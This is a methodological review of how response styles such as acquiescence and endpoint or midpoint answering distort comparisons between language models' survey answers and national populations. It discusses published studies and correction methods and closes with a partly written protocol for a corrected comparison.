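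Recording only the most common answer from repeated runs can also create endpoint responding. If a model answers 5 in 45% of its runs and spreads the rest over the other options, the recorded answer is 5. Wightman and colleagues kept the most frequent of twenty answers, so their procedure could exaggerate either endpoint or midpoint responding. Averaging the runs can only pull answers away from the endpoints.

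Recording every answer doesn't fully solve the problem for models that answer in text, because they repeat themselves. *Probable but Not Valid* sent the same 30 profiles to 31 models twenty times each. A model's answers for one person typically had an entropy of 0.32, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1.4 options, while real employees' answers to a typical item were equivalent to about 3.9. Some of that gap is reasonable, since one person's answers should vary less than a whole population's, but the models' answers were much less accurate as forecasts than the real employees' overall answer frequencies.

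The wording of the prompt also affects response style. In pilot runs for *Plausible but Not Valid*, several models tended to answer near the middle of the scale until the researchers told them to use the full range and not to give socially desirable answers. The final figures come from prompts that included these instructions, so the models would probably have been even more moderate without them.

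Refusals can change the measured style in either direction. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and picks the midpoint for 30 of them, or 37.5%. If a stricter prompt forces it to answer the other 20 and it picks the midpoint each time, the share rises to 50%. A study that drops refused questions may make a cautious model look more decisive than it is. Refusals don't explain the Lithuanian results, because the models completed the questionnaire in more than 99% of the calls that went through.

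Finally, a model may reverse the ends of the scale. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models play respondents from the 30 countries in the European Social Survey. Most questions gave the scale only as digits, and on some of them the models ranked the countries backwards. Naming the endpoints in words stopped this. If a model treats 5 as "agree" on a scale where 1 means "agree strongly", its agreement will be recorded as disagreement, and a researcher could easily mistake the error for a tendency to disagree.

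### Prompts that name a nation or use its language

If models had learned how people in each country use answer scales, giving them a national persona might make them answer in that country's style. The Lithuanian papers test this fairly directly for one country. The prompts gave the nationality, were in Lithuanian and described real employees, yet the typical model chose endpoints about a ninth as often as the employees did. This gap seems unlikely to be only an exaggeration of a real national habit. Harzing did find that Lithuanians choose the middle relatively often, but Wang cites earlier simulations of European Social Survey respondents from four countries in which the models' answers also varied far less than people's.

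The language of the questionnaire changes models' answers. When *Plausible but Not Valid* gave models the same profiles in English and in Lithuanian, the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two identical runs. The shift ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok. Differences in averages don't show whether the models chose the endpoints of the scale more often in one language, as people do in their native language.

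Naming a country strongly affects the content of simulated answers. In Wang's study, adding the country to a profile of age and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The real averages reflect each nation's response style as well as its opinions, so a model could match them by reproducing either or both. To tell these apart, a test would have to count how often each persona chooses endpoints and midpoints across unrelated subjects, and compare the counts with those of real respondents.

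Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the two kinds of prompt in 11 languages, using 63 questions from the WVS and a questionnaire by Hofstede. Telling a model to take a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's than using the country's language did, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. With every kind of prompt, the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. A tendency to give moderate answers would explain Japan's place in this group better than Western values would, since people in Japan often choose the middle of the scale.

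## Direct tests of response style in model-to-human comparisons

Countries differ in how they use answer scales, and so do models, but this doesn't show that scale use produced any published ranking of nations. Very few studies have checked. The simplest check is to invent a respondent with no opinions, find which populations are closest to it, and see whether real models are closest to the same ones.

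### Models that answered almost at random

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, compared models with an imaginary respondent that gives every option the same probability. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions cover personal facts such as sex, income and health insurance. For each question, they recorded the probability each model gave each option and compared these probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans.

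Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. To remove this preference, the researchers asked each question with the options in many orders and averaged the results. They then calculated normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when all options are equally likely. Among people, entropy varies a great deal from question to question, since about half of Americans are women but very few gave birth in the past year. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, scored close to 1 on every question. Models with that training varied more, but all were still closer to random answering than to the census. Even GPT-4, the most similar to the census, was closer to it than to random answering on only six of the 25 questions.

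A model that answers at random will seem closest to whichever population is most evenly divided. On a yes-or-no question where a share *p* of people say yes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between random answers and the population's answers is

D = −½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

This measure of how far a population's answers are from an even split is 0.02 if 60% or 40% of people say yes, and 0.51 if 90% do. It doesn't show which side the majority takes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a population spread its answers, the closer the models seemed to be to it. They found this pattern among the 50 American states and among about 60 national populations in opinion surveys that included questions from the WVS and Pew.

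The finding also suggests a different reading of an earlier result. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to Americans who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or had lower incomes. Those groups' answers were the nearest to random within their categories.

The census questions exaggerate the problem, because a language model has no sex or income and can do hardly any better than spread its answers. Averaging over answer orders can also make a model's answers look random when they aren't. A model that always picks option A gives every answer the same probability after averaging, even though its choice on each prompt is fixed. The opinion surveys are better evidence. On the American ones, the three models with the most training compute (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models) fit the pattern only after the researchers averaged over orders.

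When distance is measured by squared differences, random answers rank countries in the same order as constant midpoint answers. Random answers on a five-point scale have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so they put every country exactly 2 further away than a constant answer of 3 would.

### From flat answers to concentrated ones

Newer models tend to have the opposite problem. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured the same kind of entropy on WVS questions without assigning the models a persona. It was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.42 for OLMo 3.1 32B and 0.51 for Llama 3.1 70B. The average for people in 66 countries and regions was 0.77, and the lowest for any population was 0.66, so the models' answers were more concentrated than those of any population in the survey. Some of the contrast with the 2023 results comes from method, since Liu and colleagues did not average over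 different orders of the answer options.

A model's concentrated answers also distort rankings, but in the other direction, by putting divided countries further from the model. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports an early sign of this. GPT-3.5-Turbo most often failed to match people on the questions that divided them most, which are the questions where a model answering at random would have matched them best.

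### The European test

The most thorough check on a current ranking is the one by Wightman and colleagues, who compared ten commercial models with the 50,116 respondents of the European Social Survey. As a formula, the closeness that they averaged over questions and people is

A = 1 − |aₚ − aₘ| / R

where aₚ is a person's answer, aₘ is the model's and R is the number of options. Because some models score higher than others with everybody, they subtracted each model's overall average from its score for each country, and averaged the differences over the ten models. Scandinavian and central European countries came out above average, and some Balkan and Baltic countries below it. The gap of 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria is larger than any gap they found between social groups, such as the 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims.

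The table shows each model's average closeness to all respondents, and how far its scores for the 30 countries spread around their mean.

| Model | Average closeness | Standard deviation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.021 |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
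| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 0.584 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 0.581 | 0.030 |

Wightman and colleagues then checked for response style in two ways. They calculated each respondent's extremeness, the average distance of their answers from the middle of the scale, and plotted it against closeness to each model. They also created a midpoint model, an artificial respondent that always picks the middle of the scale, and calculated which social groups came closest to it. Its answers express no opinion, so groups can differ in closeness to it only because their own answers are nearer to or farther from the middle.

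They concluded that extremeness does not explain the core of their findings, but said it could account for part of the pattern, especially for the models that tend to answer in the middle.

### How much the European test shows

The two checks are really one. The midpoint model's distance from a person is the person's own distance from the middle, which is also the definition of extremeness. On a five-point scale, if extremeness *e* runs from 0 to 1 with 1 meaning endpoints only, the midpoint model's closeness is exactly

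A = 1 − 0.4e

The plot of extremeness includes an average for each country, but the published results for the midpoint model cover only social groups, such as levels of education and types of religion. For a claim about nations, it would be more useful to compare the midpoint model's ranking of the 30 countries with each real model's, and the data to do this already exist.

A high overall score is also not enough to show that a model shares people's values. If people used every option equally often, the midpoint model would score about 0.75, and a model that answered at random would score about 0.67. (If R were the largest possible distance instead of the number of options, these figures would be about 0.71 and 0.61.) Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score of the ten models, 0.745, which is about what the midpoint model would get without having any opinions. The comparison is rough because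 Europeans don't actually use all options equally often.

Six of the ten models score between 0.58 and 0.61, no better than random answers would. To score that low, a model has to take positions that many Europeans reject. These models may deny having an inner life and so answer "not like me at all" to most of Schwartz's portraits, which make up 21 of the 47 questions. They come from three companies but answered much like one another, as they would if they shared this habit. They are less likely to have misread the direction of the scale, as Wang's small models did, because the prompts labeled both ends of each scale in words.

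### Which Claude model favoured the middle

The two models that favour the midpoint are Mistral Large and either Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.6, depending on whether the main text or the appendix is right. Mistral Large and Opus 4.7 have the smallest differences between countries in the table. If they are the two models, favouring the midpoint is associated with small national differences and is a poor explanation for the ranking. But Opus 4.6 has the largest differences of all ten models. A respondent's country alone explains 27.8% of the variation in individual closeness to Opus 4.6, compared with 7.3% for Mistral Large. If Opus 4.6 is the one that favours the midpoint, response style could explain some of the largest national differences in the study.

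The appendix infers that Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large favour middle options from a negative correlation between how extreme people's answers were and how close those people were to the models. The same correlation would also appear if the models took sides against the people who feel most strongly. Counting how often each model chose a middle option would be a better test.

### Evidence that opinions matter too

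Three other results support the conclusion of Wightman and colleagues. One is that the pattern of countries was similar across models, including those that score far below what a model that chose midpoints would. A habit of choosing the middle can't explain why models without that habit also favour Sweden.

Country also explained a much smaller share of the differences in closeness to the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models when the researchers used only Schwartz's portraits than when they used the full set, which adds questions on subjects such as gay rights, relations between men and women, and trust. National response style should affect the portraits as well, since the groups Smith and colleagues studied differed about as much in endpoint use on portraits as on statements. If country matters mainly on social and political questions, differences of opinion are a more likely cause than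 response style.

The third result is that the differences between countries hardly shrank when the samples were matched on social background. Wightman and colleagues gave more weight to respondents whose background was unusual for their country, so that all 30 samples had a similar mix of education, income, age, religion and other traits. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation across countries fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Bulgaria's low score therefore doesn't come from having, say, fewer graduates who answer as graduates do everywhere. The weighting also removes differences caused by response styles that go with schooling or age, but not those caused by a style that people in a country share regardless of background.

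Acquiescence remains untested, because a measure of extremeness can miss it completely. On a six-option portrait, answers of 3 and 4 are equally far from the centre, so a person who moves from 4 to 3 out of readiness to agree is no more extreme. But if the model answered 4, that person's closeness to it on the question falls from 1 to 0.83. If people in one country rated every portrait 0.3 points more "like me" than people in another, the difference would be about half that between Thais and Swedes in the data of Smith and colleagues. Because portraits make up 21 of the 47 questions, this could change the country's score by up to 0.022, a quarter of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. The change would be that large only if every shift were away from the model's answer, so the real figure is probably lower.

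### Subtracting the midpoint model

A researcher could try to remove the effect of extremeness by subtracting the midpoint model's closeness to a country from the real model's closeness to that country. Whether this works depends on where the real model's answers fall. For example, suppose 60% of people in each of two countries favour a policy and 40% oppose it, but people answer 4 or 2 in the moderate country and 5 or 1 in the emphatic one.

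| Model's answer | Closeness, moderate country | Closeness, emphatic country | Minus midpoint model, moderate | Minus midpoint model, emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

Opinion is the same in both countries, so a fair measure should put them equally close to the model. If the model answers 4, the raw scores favour the moderate country by 0.20, and the subtraction removes the whole difference. If it answers 5, the raw scores are nearly equal, and the subtraction creates a large difference in favour of the emphatic country. The midpoint model is therefore a good baseline for models that stay near the middle but a misleading one for models that choose endpoints.

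The table also shows a weakness of averaging over ten models. A model that answers 4 is closer to the moderate country, and a model that answers 5 is slightly closer to the emphatic country, so averaging over both kinds of model partly cancels these effects. Response style could therefore strongly affect the ranking for a single model but have little effect on the combined ranking that Wightman and colleagues report.

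### A moderate middle ground

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, concluded that models represent a moderate cultural middle ground. They told ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer Hofstede's Values Survey Module as an average person from each of 20 countries, and repeated this in 20 languages. The survey's 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions. Whichever country a model was answering for, its scores were close together and near the middle on almost every dimension. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

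Playing a respondent is also the situation in which models avoid endpoints most clearly, as *Probable but Not Valid* found with Lithuanian employees. The middle ground could therefore be a habit of using the scale instead of a set of moderate values. Hofstede's scoring makes this even more likely. According to *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), the score for power distance is

35(m₇ − m₂) + 25(m₂₀ − m₂₃) + C

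where m₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. The other five scores have the same form. A respondent who gives the same answer to every question gets C on all six dimensions, and it makes no difference whether that answer is "of moderate importance" or "of utmost importance". Subtraction cancels any habit that raises all answers equally, but a model that barely varies its answers will still come out with a middling culture.

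The position of the middle also depends on the scoring. Without the constant, power distance can run from −240 to 240. If a researcher converts that range to a scale of 0 to 100, a respondent who gives the same answer to every question scores exactly 50, and changing one answer by one point moves the score by only 5 or 7 points. Sukiennik and colleagues converted all scores to this scale to match Hofstede's national figures. The models' original answers would show whether they chose the middle option or gave similar answers throughout.

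Sukiennik and colleagues noticed that ranking countries by their plain distance from the models favors countries near the world average. India would have ranked first, which they attributed to its near-average scores. They therefore calculated a deviation ratio by dividing each country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country. The United States had the highest ratio (1.99), followed by Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), and India and Spain (both 1.02). Bangladesh had the lowest (0.59).

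A model that ignored the instructions and always produced the world average would get a ratio of 1 for every country. Fifteen of the 20 countries have ratios below 1, so on this measure the world average matches those 15 better than the models did.

The ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of a constant answer, either. Suppose the world average on one dimension is 55 and a model always scores 50. A country at 45 gets a ratio of 2, while a country at 65, equally far from the average, gets 0.67. The high ratio for the United States could mean that models successfully changed their answers when playing Americans, or that their usual answers were already on the American side of the average. The second possibility is unlikely to be due to luck, because the ratio combines six dimensions. An American leaning in the models would explain it better, and that would reflect values more than scale use.

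### Ranking the nations again

No published study appears to have removed response style from people's answers and then re-ranked nations by how closely they match a model. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they corrected only the models' answers. They asked six models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, and compared these estimates with the real distributions in 66 countries and regions. When the prompt named no country, OLMo 3.1 most closely matched the United States, followed by Mongolia, although its training text contained almost no Mongolian.

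This seems to be because Mongolians' answers and the stated percentages are both spread unusually evenly across the options. Liu and colleagues calculated how close each country's answers are to an equal split across the options. Their measure is one minus the Wasserstein distance, where the distance is expressed as a fraction of the scale's length.

| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
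| Equal shares | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.906 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.879 | 0.783 | 0.905 |

OLMo's score for Mongolia is only 0.025 higher than equal shares would get. By this measure, Mongolia is not much closer to OLMo than Myanmar, where the gain is 0.017. The gain for the United States is 0.092, which makes its closeness to OLMo much harder to dismiss.

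To correct the stated percentages, Liu and colleagues mixed them with the much more concentrated probabilities that each model gave to the options when it had to pick one. Averaged over the six models, Mongolia fell by 11.3 places, Mexico by 9.0 and Thailand by 7.3, while the Netherlands rose by 15.2, Germany by 12.2 and New Zealand by 9.7. The last three are also the countries that Pourdavood found closest to Claude with a different method, which gives some support to both results.

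The overall order changed much less. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 across models, and Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stayed at the bottom. Liu and colleagues also report that the United States and Northern Ireland remained in the top two for every model, but this can't be right for OLMo, since Mongolia was second before the correction. Small changes in score moved countries many places. Mongolia's score fell by 0.034 on average, and New Zealand rose almost ten places without a change in its own score. Scores in the middle of the ranking are evidently so close together that a country's exact position there means little.

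Liu and colleagues argue that the new ranking is more accurate because it agrees better with models' knowledge of everyday life in 11 of the countries. In ten of 12 comparisons, the corrected scores correlated more strongly with this knowledge than the stated percentages did. But a model's knowledge of a country can be accurate even if its values differ from that country's, so the test relies on an assumed link between knowledge and values that the ranking ought to establish. All 12 comparisons also use the same 11 countries, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests.

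The correction does not change the human answers, so the even spread of Mongolians' answers could still come from real disagreement or from a habit of using the whole scale.

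## Correcting for response style, in people and in models

Psychologists have long corrected for response style in people by adjusting the answers of large samples after a survey, or by changing the questions so that response style affects the answers less. A language model is a single respondent, so some of these methods work for it unchanged, some need adapting and some don't work at all.

### Subtracting a person's average

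Shalom Schwartz recommends within-person centring for the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey (ESS). A researcher subtracts the average of all a respondent's ratings from the respondent's score for each value. If someone's ratings average 4.5, scores of 5 for tradition and 3 for power become 0.5 and −1.5. Another person who rates everything one point lower gets the same centred scores. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, quote Schwartz's reasoning that people act on trade-offs between values, so a researcher should measure each value's importance relative to the others.

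The average rating is a plausible sign of acquiescence because the portraits cover values that conflict. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) arranges the values in a circle, with concern for others opposite power and achievement, and tradition, conformity and security opposite independence and excitement. Someone who rates all of them highly probably gives high ratings in general.

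Centring can reverse a ranking. In an earlier example, a model that tended to agree gave the answers 4, 3, 4 and 3. A country with the same pattern of opinions but a weaker tendency to agree was at a squared distance of 0.81 from the model, while a country with an unrelated pattern was closer, at 0.50. After centring, the model and the first country both have answers of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the distance between them is 0. The second country stays at 0.50, and the country that shares the model's opinions now ranks first.

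The method needs only the respondent's own answers, so it works for a single model. It removes acquiescence but doesn't change the spread of the answers. Smith and colleagues point out that on the portraits it may also remove some extreme responding. Their participants chose the "very much like me" end for 20% of portraits and the other end for only 10%, so people with high average ratings also tended to choose more endpoints. On agree–disagree statements the two styles were unrelated, and correcting for one did not correct for the other.

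### Dividing by the spread

Within-person standardisation adds a second step. If ȳ is the mean of a respondent's answers and s their standard deviation, the corrected answer to question j is

zⱼ = (yⱼ − ȳ) / s

Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, trace the subtraction to Geert Hofstede's work in 1980. They also summarise a 2004 review by Ronald Fischer, which found that adjustments of this within-person kind were the most common ones in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*. (Their sample code for the full formula has a misplaced bracket and divides only the mean by the spread.)

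In the example with countries E and M, standardisation turns both the model's answers and E's into 1, −1, 1 and −1. It turns M's answers into 1, −1, −1 and 1, so E becomes the country closer to the model.

Researchers have to standardise each person's answers before averaging across people. Suppose one person answers 5 and 1 to two statements, and another answers 2 and 4. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the pair seems to prefer the first statement. After standardisation, the first person's scores are 1 and −1 and the second person's are −1 and 1. Both statements then average zero, as they should when one person is on each side. The first person counted twice as much as the second in the raw averages because they used the ends of the scale. Researchers can't correct this from published national averages alone. Centring, which only subtracts each person's mean, gives the same result before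 or after averaging, as long as everyone answered every question.

Standardisation divides by the spread of a model's answers, so it can't be used on a model that answers 3 to everything. If a model answers 3 to nearly everything, standardisation makes its few other answers look like strong opinions. Correlation has the same weakness.

### What centring and standardisation can destroy

Fischer and Milfont warn that a researcher who standardised the body measurements of a mouse and an elephant might conclude that the mouse had the longer tail, when it is longer only relative to the rest of the mouse's body. Centred values have the same limitation, because they show what a respondent cares about most but not how much the respondent cares about any of it.

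The loss is greatest when all the questions point the same way. If one country answers 4 to each of three statements in favour of tolerance and another answers 2 to each, both have centred scores of 0 on all three, so the disagreement no longer shows. Centring Pourdavood's eight questions about neighbours on their own would cause this problem. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, therefore advise against standardisation unless a questionnaire covers many different subjects.

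Even on a varied questionnaire, the average that centring removes may reflect more than response style. Borg and Bardi studied 54,673 people in 29 countries who took part in the 2012 ESS. A person's average rating of the portraits correlated at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, at 0.22 with a sense of direction in life and at 0.21 with optimism. They suggest that people with high averages are guided more by values of every kind. But the well-being questions are ratings too, and someone who tends to give high answers would do so on both sets. The correlation with attending religious services, which people are less likely to exaggerate out of habit, was only 0.07. Borg and Bardi had expected this correlation to be weak, so it fits either explanation.

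Centring also changes the correlations between answers. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so if one rises, others must fall. If k scores have equal variance, their average correlation must be −1/(k − 1) whatever people believe, which is −0.11 for Schwartz's ten values. Fischer and Milfont applied the correction to a 50-item personality test taken by 150 students, and three of the five personality factors no longer matched the originals adequately. A test of which opinions go together, like Libovický's, should therefore use uncorrected answers.

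Some other adjustments would defeat the purpose of the comparison. For example, subtracting each country's average on a question leaves every country with an average of zero on that question.

### Opposed statements

Balanced items separate agreement from opinion more directly. Suppose a respondent answers 5, on a scale from 1 to 5, to a statement that the government should reduce differences in income, and 4 to a statement that large differences are acceptable. Let F be the answer to the first and R the answer to the second. Acquiescence a and content c are then

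a = (F + R)/2 − 3 = 1.5

c = (F + 6 − R)/2 = 3.5

The respondent leans towards agreement by a point and a half and only slightly favours redistribution. The first answer alone would have suggested strong support.

The correction is incomplete for people with strong opinions. Someone who would otherwise answer 5 and 1, but tends to agree by one extra point, can raise only the second answer because 5 is the top of the scale. The answers become 5 and 2, which gives an acquiescence score of 0.5 instead of 1 and a content score of 4.5 instead of 5. The correction also doesn't remove extreme responding.

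Good reversed statements are hard to write. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note that people may answer a reversed statement differently because they interpret it differently, rather than because of acquiescence. Models can misread reversed statements too, as many of the decision models in *Probable but Not Valid* seem to have done. Smith and colleagues used a self-image questionnaire whose reversed items avoided negative wording. For instance, a statement about liking to be similar to others can reverse one about liking to be different without using the word "not".

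Many questions in the World Values Survey (WVS) are not paired with an opposite statement. Its statements about men and women mostly express the traditional view, such as that men make better political leaders, so people who tend to agree with statements look more traditional. A researcher can write the missing opposites and give them to a model, but the people who took the survey never answered them.

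### Estimating acquiescence as a factor

With balanced items and a sample of people, researchers can estimate acquiescence from how answers vary together. Billiet and McClendon proposed a method of this kind in 2000, and Welkenhuysen-Gybels, Billiet and Cambré applied one to comparisons between countries in 2003. In a simplified version, person i's answer to statement j is

yᵢⱼ = τⱼ + kⱼηᵢ + aᵢ + εᵢⱼ

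where τ is the statement's typical answer, η is the person's opinion, a is the person's acquiescence and ε is random error. The coefficient k is 1 for statements in favour of a value and −1 for statements against it, while acquiescence raises every answer. Let V(η) and V(a) be the variances of opinion and acquiescence across people, and C their covariance. The covariances between answers are then

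- two statements in favour: V(η) + V(a) + 2C
- two statements against: V(η) + V(a) − 2C
- one of each: V(a) − V(η)

If a researcher finds covariances of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.4, the only solution is V(η) = 0.5, V(a) = 0.1 and C = 0.05.

The positive C means that people who hold the value also agree more readily. Centring would treat that extra agreement as pure response style, whereas the factor model can keep the connection between the two. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend the factor model, provided that the survey has balanced items on at least two subjects with the same response scale. The model needs a second subject because k varies between real statements and has to be estimated. If the survey covered only one subject, the model could count part of the opinion as acquiescence and fit just as well. A second subject prevents this because opinions about religion, for example, would then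 have to affect answers about taxes, which the model rules out.

Billiet and Davidov, cited by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, found that an acquiescence factor was stable over four years in the same respondents, so the method seems to measure a lasting habit. The method does not correct for a tendency to choose endpoints or midpoints.

A single language model has no covariances across respondents, so Meyer and colleagues treated 56 models as a sample. This shows how models differ from one another but is not enough to correct any one of them. A researcher could instead take τ and k from human data and find the values of η and a that best fit one model's answers. This assumes that the model understands the statements as people do, which is not true of models that misread reversed statements.

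### Separating direction from strength

Dividing by the spread removes real strength of feeling along with extreme responding. Item response models, which psychologists also use to score tests, offer a more careful way to estimate the habit. Martijn de Jong and colleagues (2008) recoded each answer as an endpoint or not. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that person i chooses an endpoint on question j is

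P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θ is the person's tendency to choose endpoints, β is how strong that tendency must be for an endpoint answer to be more likely than not, and α is how sharply the question distinguishes people with different tendencies. Unlike a simple count of endpoints, the model accounts for questions on which nearly everybody feels strongly.

Ulf Böckenholt's response trees divide an answer into up to three decisions. The respondent first decides whether to choose the midpoint (with probability m), then whether to agree (d), and then whether to go to the endpoint (e). On a five-point scale,

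P(3) = m

P(4) = (1 − m) · d · (1 − e)

P(5) = (1 − m) · d · e

and the formulas for 1 and 2 use 1 − d in place of d. A researcher who wants to compare opinions can compare d and set the other two aside.

Trees work for a single model if it returns a probability for each option. For Jev 1.13's probabilities on the statement about planning (0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01), m is 0.53, d is 0.31/0.47, or 0.66, and e is 0.02/0.47, or 0.04. Excluding the midpoint, the model favours agreement over disagreement by almost two to one. For models that answer in text, repeated runs can provide the probabilities, although many models give the same answer so often that most estimates would be 0 or 1.

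A high e can come from strong feeling or from habit, so a tree still needs questions on unrelated subjects to tell the two apart. Acquiescence still affects d, so the method also needs balanced items.

### Ranking and choosing

Respondents who have to rank options can't agree with all of them or choose the end of a scale. Harzing and colleagues gave MBA students in 20 countries short descriptions of six management problems, each with a set of possible solutions, and asked them to rank the best three solutions. The analysis used four of the problems, with seven solutions each. The chosen solutions scored 3, 2 and 1 and the rest 0, so every student's scores for a problem added up to 6 and had the same spread.

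The rankings grouped the countries in a familiar way, with Canada, the United States, Ireland and Britain close together. Harzing and colleagues conclude that ranking is generally better than rating. However, the ratings in their comparison were about what students wanted from a job, so the two sets of answers differed in subject as well as format.

A milder remedy is to offer seven options on the rating scale instead of five, but this reduces endpoint answers partly because the two endpoints make up a smaller share of the options. Random answers would put 40% at the endpoints of a five-point scale and 29% at those of a seven-point scale. In Harzing and colleagues' data, the share fell from 28.2% to 23.2%, a smaller drop than chance would predict. The five-point and seven-point surveys also used different students and partly different questions.

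Best–worst scaling makes ranking easier by showing a few options at a time. For example, a researcher can arrange seven values in seven sets of three so that every pair appears together exactly once. The respondent picks the most and least important value in each set. A value's score is the number of times it was picked as most important minus the number of times it was picked as least important. Each value appears in three sets, so scores run from −3 to 3. Forced-choice questionnaires such as the OPQ32 work on the same principle.

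The scores again add up to zero for everyone. Schwartz explains that ranking gives the relative importance of values, whereas rating gives their absolute importance, so a person who cares deeply about all seven values and one who cares about none can get identical results.

The main danger with models is that the order of the options considerably changes their answers to multiple-choice questions. Three options have only six possible orders, so a researcher can use them all. Human answers for comparison are harder to find, because the big surveys mostly use ratings. The WVS has some multiple-choice questions, including one that asks people to pick up to five qualities, from a list of 11, that children should learn at home.

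### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King and colleagues proposed another solution in 2004. Their method keeps the rating scale but measures how each person uses it. Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people, whose descriptions are the same for everyone. In King's best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. When the researchers compared these self-ratings with the ratings of the fictional people, Mexico came out higher than China.

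Suppose three vignettes describe people with little, some and much respect for tradition. One respondent rates them 2, 3 and 5 and gives herself 4. Another rates them 1, 2 and 4 and gives himself 3. Both place themselves between the second and third vignettes, so they get the same corrected score although their self-ratings differ. The method can correct for the reference-group effect as well as for response style, because the vignette ratings show what each person counts as traditional.

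The vignette method works only if people everywhere understand the vignettes the same way and apply the same standards to themselves as to the fictional people. The second condition is doubtful for a model whose answers readily rate how traditional a fictional farmer is but state that the model has no traditions of its own. The values questions in the WVS and the ESS have no vignettes, so a corrected comparison would require a new survey of people.

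### Comparing the corrections

In *On enhancing the cross-cultural comparability of Likert-Scale Personality and Value Measures*, He, Van De Vijver and colleagues (2017) tried several procedures on the same data, from university students in 16 countries, and tested whether each one made the answers more comparable across countries.

| Procedure | Effect on comparability |
|---|---|
| Anchoring vignettes | Slightly better |
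| Averaging items in small groups before analysis | Slightly better |
| Adjusting for measured response styles | No change |
| Within-person correction (ipsatisation) | Worse |
| Treating answers as ordered categories, not as numbers | Better |

No procedure achieved the level of measurement invariance needed to compare national averages, and the vignettes were not equivalent across countries. But adjusting for measured response styles was the only procedure that seemed to make national conscientiousness scores agree better with outside evidence. Both results can hold because a test of invariance can miss a response style that shifts all of a country's answers equally. Removing that shift would correct the averages without improving the test result.

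The choice of correction can also affect the conclusion. *An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures* (2020) found that average scores and the relations between them varied with the procedure. The corrections changed scores least for girls who had never repeated a school year and for students who were good at mathematics. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas also report that two common measures of acquiescence gave the same overall level but barely agreed on which people showed it.

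Replacing the agree–disagree format doesn't solve the problem either. Schwartz designed the portraits partly to avoid the ambiguities of ordinary rating scales, but Smith and colleagues found that the portraits change who acquiesces without eliminating acquiescence.

### How many questions one model needs

A nation's acquiescence is an average over thousands of people, but a model's depends on a single set of answers. If a model's answers to balanced statements vary by about one point from statement to statement, apart from any response style, the standard error of its acquiescence over n statements is about 1/√n points. With the 19 statements that Smith and colleagues used, the standard error would be 0.23 points. The acquiescence of the national and ethnic groups in their study had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points, so 19 statements can't show which group's acquiescence a model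 shares. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take 400 statements.

Running the same 19 statements hundreds of times would not help much, because repetition averages out the randomness between runs but not the peculiarities of the statements. A researcher can ask a model 400 extra questions in minutes, though no survey could ask people that many.

### A protocol for a corrected comparison

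The eleventh wave of the ESS is a good place to start the comparison, because individual answers are available and Wightman and colleagues have already adapted its questions for models.

1. Ask the model all 53 items in their set without naming a country. Nine of these items are three questions in three versions each, so they also show how much a change of format affects the answers. Use at least twenty runs, put labels on the scales in words, reverse the order of the options in half the runs, and keep every answer.
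2. Check that the model reads each scale in the right direction. *Probable but Not Valid* recommends including an item with a known answer, such as "I usually resist new ideas", which employees tend to reject.
3. Measure the model's response style separately with 200 pairs of opposed statements on unrelated and uncontroversial subjects. Record acquiescence and the shares of endpoint and midpoint answers.
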